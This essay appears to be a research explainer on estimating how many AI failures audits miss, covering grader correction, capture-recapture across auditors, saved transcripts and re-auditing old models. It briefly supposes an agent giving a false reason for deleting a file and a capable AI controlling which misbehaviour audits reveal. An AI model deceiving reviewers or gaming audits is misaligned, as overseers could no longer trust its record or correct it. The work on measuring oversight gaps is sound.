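Reading 20,000 transcripts takes a lot of work, so developers may prefer to use an AI grader and the Rogan–Gladen correction. This is risky when failures are rare. If a grader with 50% sensitivity flags 1.5% of transcripts, the corrected failure rate is 1% if its specificity is 99%, but zero if its specificity is 98.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. The correction also needs enough examples checked by people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity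 for one data set was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

No correction can help if the automated check flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in *Catching One in Five*. The agent's automated check reported no failures in a batch of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In another batch of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the company had not connected these notes to the check.

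Epidemiologists have also estimated missing cases from deaths, which countries usually record better than infections. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* did this for 210 countries and territories. If 1% of people with symptoms normally die, and a country records five deaths per 100 confirmed cases, it has probably confirmed about a fifth of its symptomatic cases. A developer could likewise start from failures that customers can hardly miss, such as a deleted database. If one failure in 200 deleted a database, ten deleted databases would imply about 2,000 failures. But the developer would first have to measure that ratio, and a new model could change it.

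### Overlap between independent auditors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many types of failure auditors have missed. Here it counts types of failure, not affected sessions.

Suppose one auditor finds 40 types of failure in a model, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second auditor has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the second auditor finds 30% of all types, then the 30 on the second list imply a total of 100:

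40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the auditors have found 58 types (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that a type on one auditor's list is as likely as any other type to be on the second auditor's list. Auditors with similar methods break this assumption, because they tend to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones. Suppose the model has another 100 types that neither auditor's tests can trigger. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 types, with 12 on both, and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 200. If instead one auditor mainly tests coding and the other mainly tests medical advice, the overlap will be small and the estimate may be too high.

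In one real example, two people independently labelled the same 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17, only one more than the 16 they had found between them. But they read the same transcripts with the same written guidelines, so they probably missed some of the same defects.

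In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) examine what can be inferred from the overlap between AI agents' selections when the agents decide which items a human expert sees. In their example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers for a conference, and experts accept 120 of those. The overlap between the reviewers' selections implies that at least 150 acceptable papers are among the 800 that no reviewer selected, so the reviewers found at most 44% of the acceptable papers. This holds only if a paper chosen by one reviewer is at least as likely as other papers to be chosen by another reviewer.

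The overlap sets no useful upper limit on how many papers the AI reviewers missed. To get one, experts would have to read a random sample of the rejected papers. By reading 192 of the 800 rejected papers, they could estimate the number missed to within 50 papers at 95% confidence. They wouldn't need a larger sample if the conference added more AI reviewers.

Auditors from different companies may be less likely to miss the same failures. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and xAI looked for defects planted in a set of instructions. Each company's model missed different defects, and together they found them all. This result may not extend to defects that weren't planted, since Kim and colleagues found considerable overlap in models' ordinary mistakes.

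A related method estimates how often people will meet an undiscovered failure, rather than how many types remain. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If users send 500 reports and 15 defects appear only once, the chance that the next report concerns a new defect is about 3%. This estimate is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, it was below the true value in 43% of samples. The method also can't account for failures that users never recognise.

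### Why AI has no antibody test

An antibody test can detect a past infection in someone who never felt ill and is no longer infectious. Antibodies fade, as *Occurrence of COVID-19 Symptoms During SARS-CoV-2 Infection Defines Waning of Humoral Immunity* describes, but they last long enough for a survey to find many cases that doctors missed.

AI systems have no comparable mark of past failure that remains after the failure stops. When a session ends, its context normally disappears. An assistant that has dropped harmful text from its memory may be identical to one that never had it. If a failure comes from the weights, each occurrence leaves them unchanged, so they contain no record of how often it has happened.

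Saved transcripts are the closest substitute for antibody tests. They can reveal old failures once reviewers know what to look for, and a company can search millions of them. But a transcript only records what the system did and wrote. If an agent gave a plausible false reason for deleting a file, a reviewer might read the whole record and see nothing wrong. An antibody test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the patient's account.

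### Testing old models with new audits

Old models can at least be tested again. EleutherAI proposes a grid that applies audits from different dates to models from different dates. The percentages below are invented, and each is the share of tasks in which an audit finds misbehaviour:

| | Audit 1 | Audit 2 | Audit 3 | Audit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Model 2 | – | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
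| Model 3 | – | – | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Model 4 | – | – | – | 2.0% |

A developer that tested only its newest model would see 2% every time and might conclude that nothing had changed. The first row is more informative, because if Model 1's rate levels off at about 4%, the original audit probably found only half of its misbehaviour. In the last column, Model 4 may have the lowest rate because it is the hardest to audit rather than the safest, since EleutherAI expects audits to be weakest on the newest models.

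There is some evidence that newer audits find more misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's reports on its models include scores for such behaviour from Petri, an auditing toolkit, and each new report rescores some older models. EleutherAI found that a model's scores tended to rise from one report to the next. The model's weights had not changed, so the rise must have come from changes in the audit.

This does not show that the newer audits were more accurate. The scores are ratings from 1 to 10, not failure rates. The AI models that judged the results changed with each report, so a stricter judge could have raised the scores without finding any new misbehaviour. EleutherAI also had to read the values off bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points.

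EleutherAI predicts that the scores of old models will eventually level off, provided the audits use tasks typical of the period when developers used those models. Scores could level off because little misbehaviour remains to be found, or because audits have stopped improving. EleutherAI therefore also looks for evidence that the same new audits still reveal previously missed problems in newer models. Both signs together would be good evidence that an old model's measured rate is close to its true rate.

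They would not be proof, because all the audits could share a blind spot, just as two auditors can. EleutherAI also accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might control which misbehaviour it revealed, so that old models appeared fully examined while new problems kept turning up elsewhere. But EleutherAI thinks this would be hard to sustain.

The answer would also come late, because by the time Model 1's rate levelled off, the developer would be using Model 4, whose detected share could be quite different. The grid is possible only if developers keep old weights, old audits and realistic samples of the work the models did. Some of that work is hard to reproduce, because agents search the web and the pages they found may have changed. One policy EleutherAI suggests in response is to use older, better-tested models instead of the newest ones to develop new AI systems.
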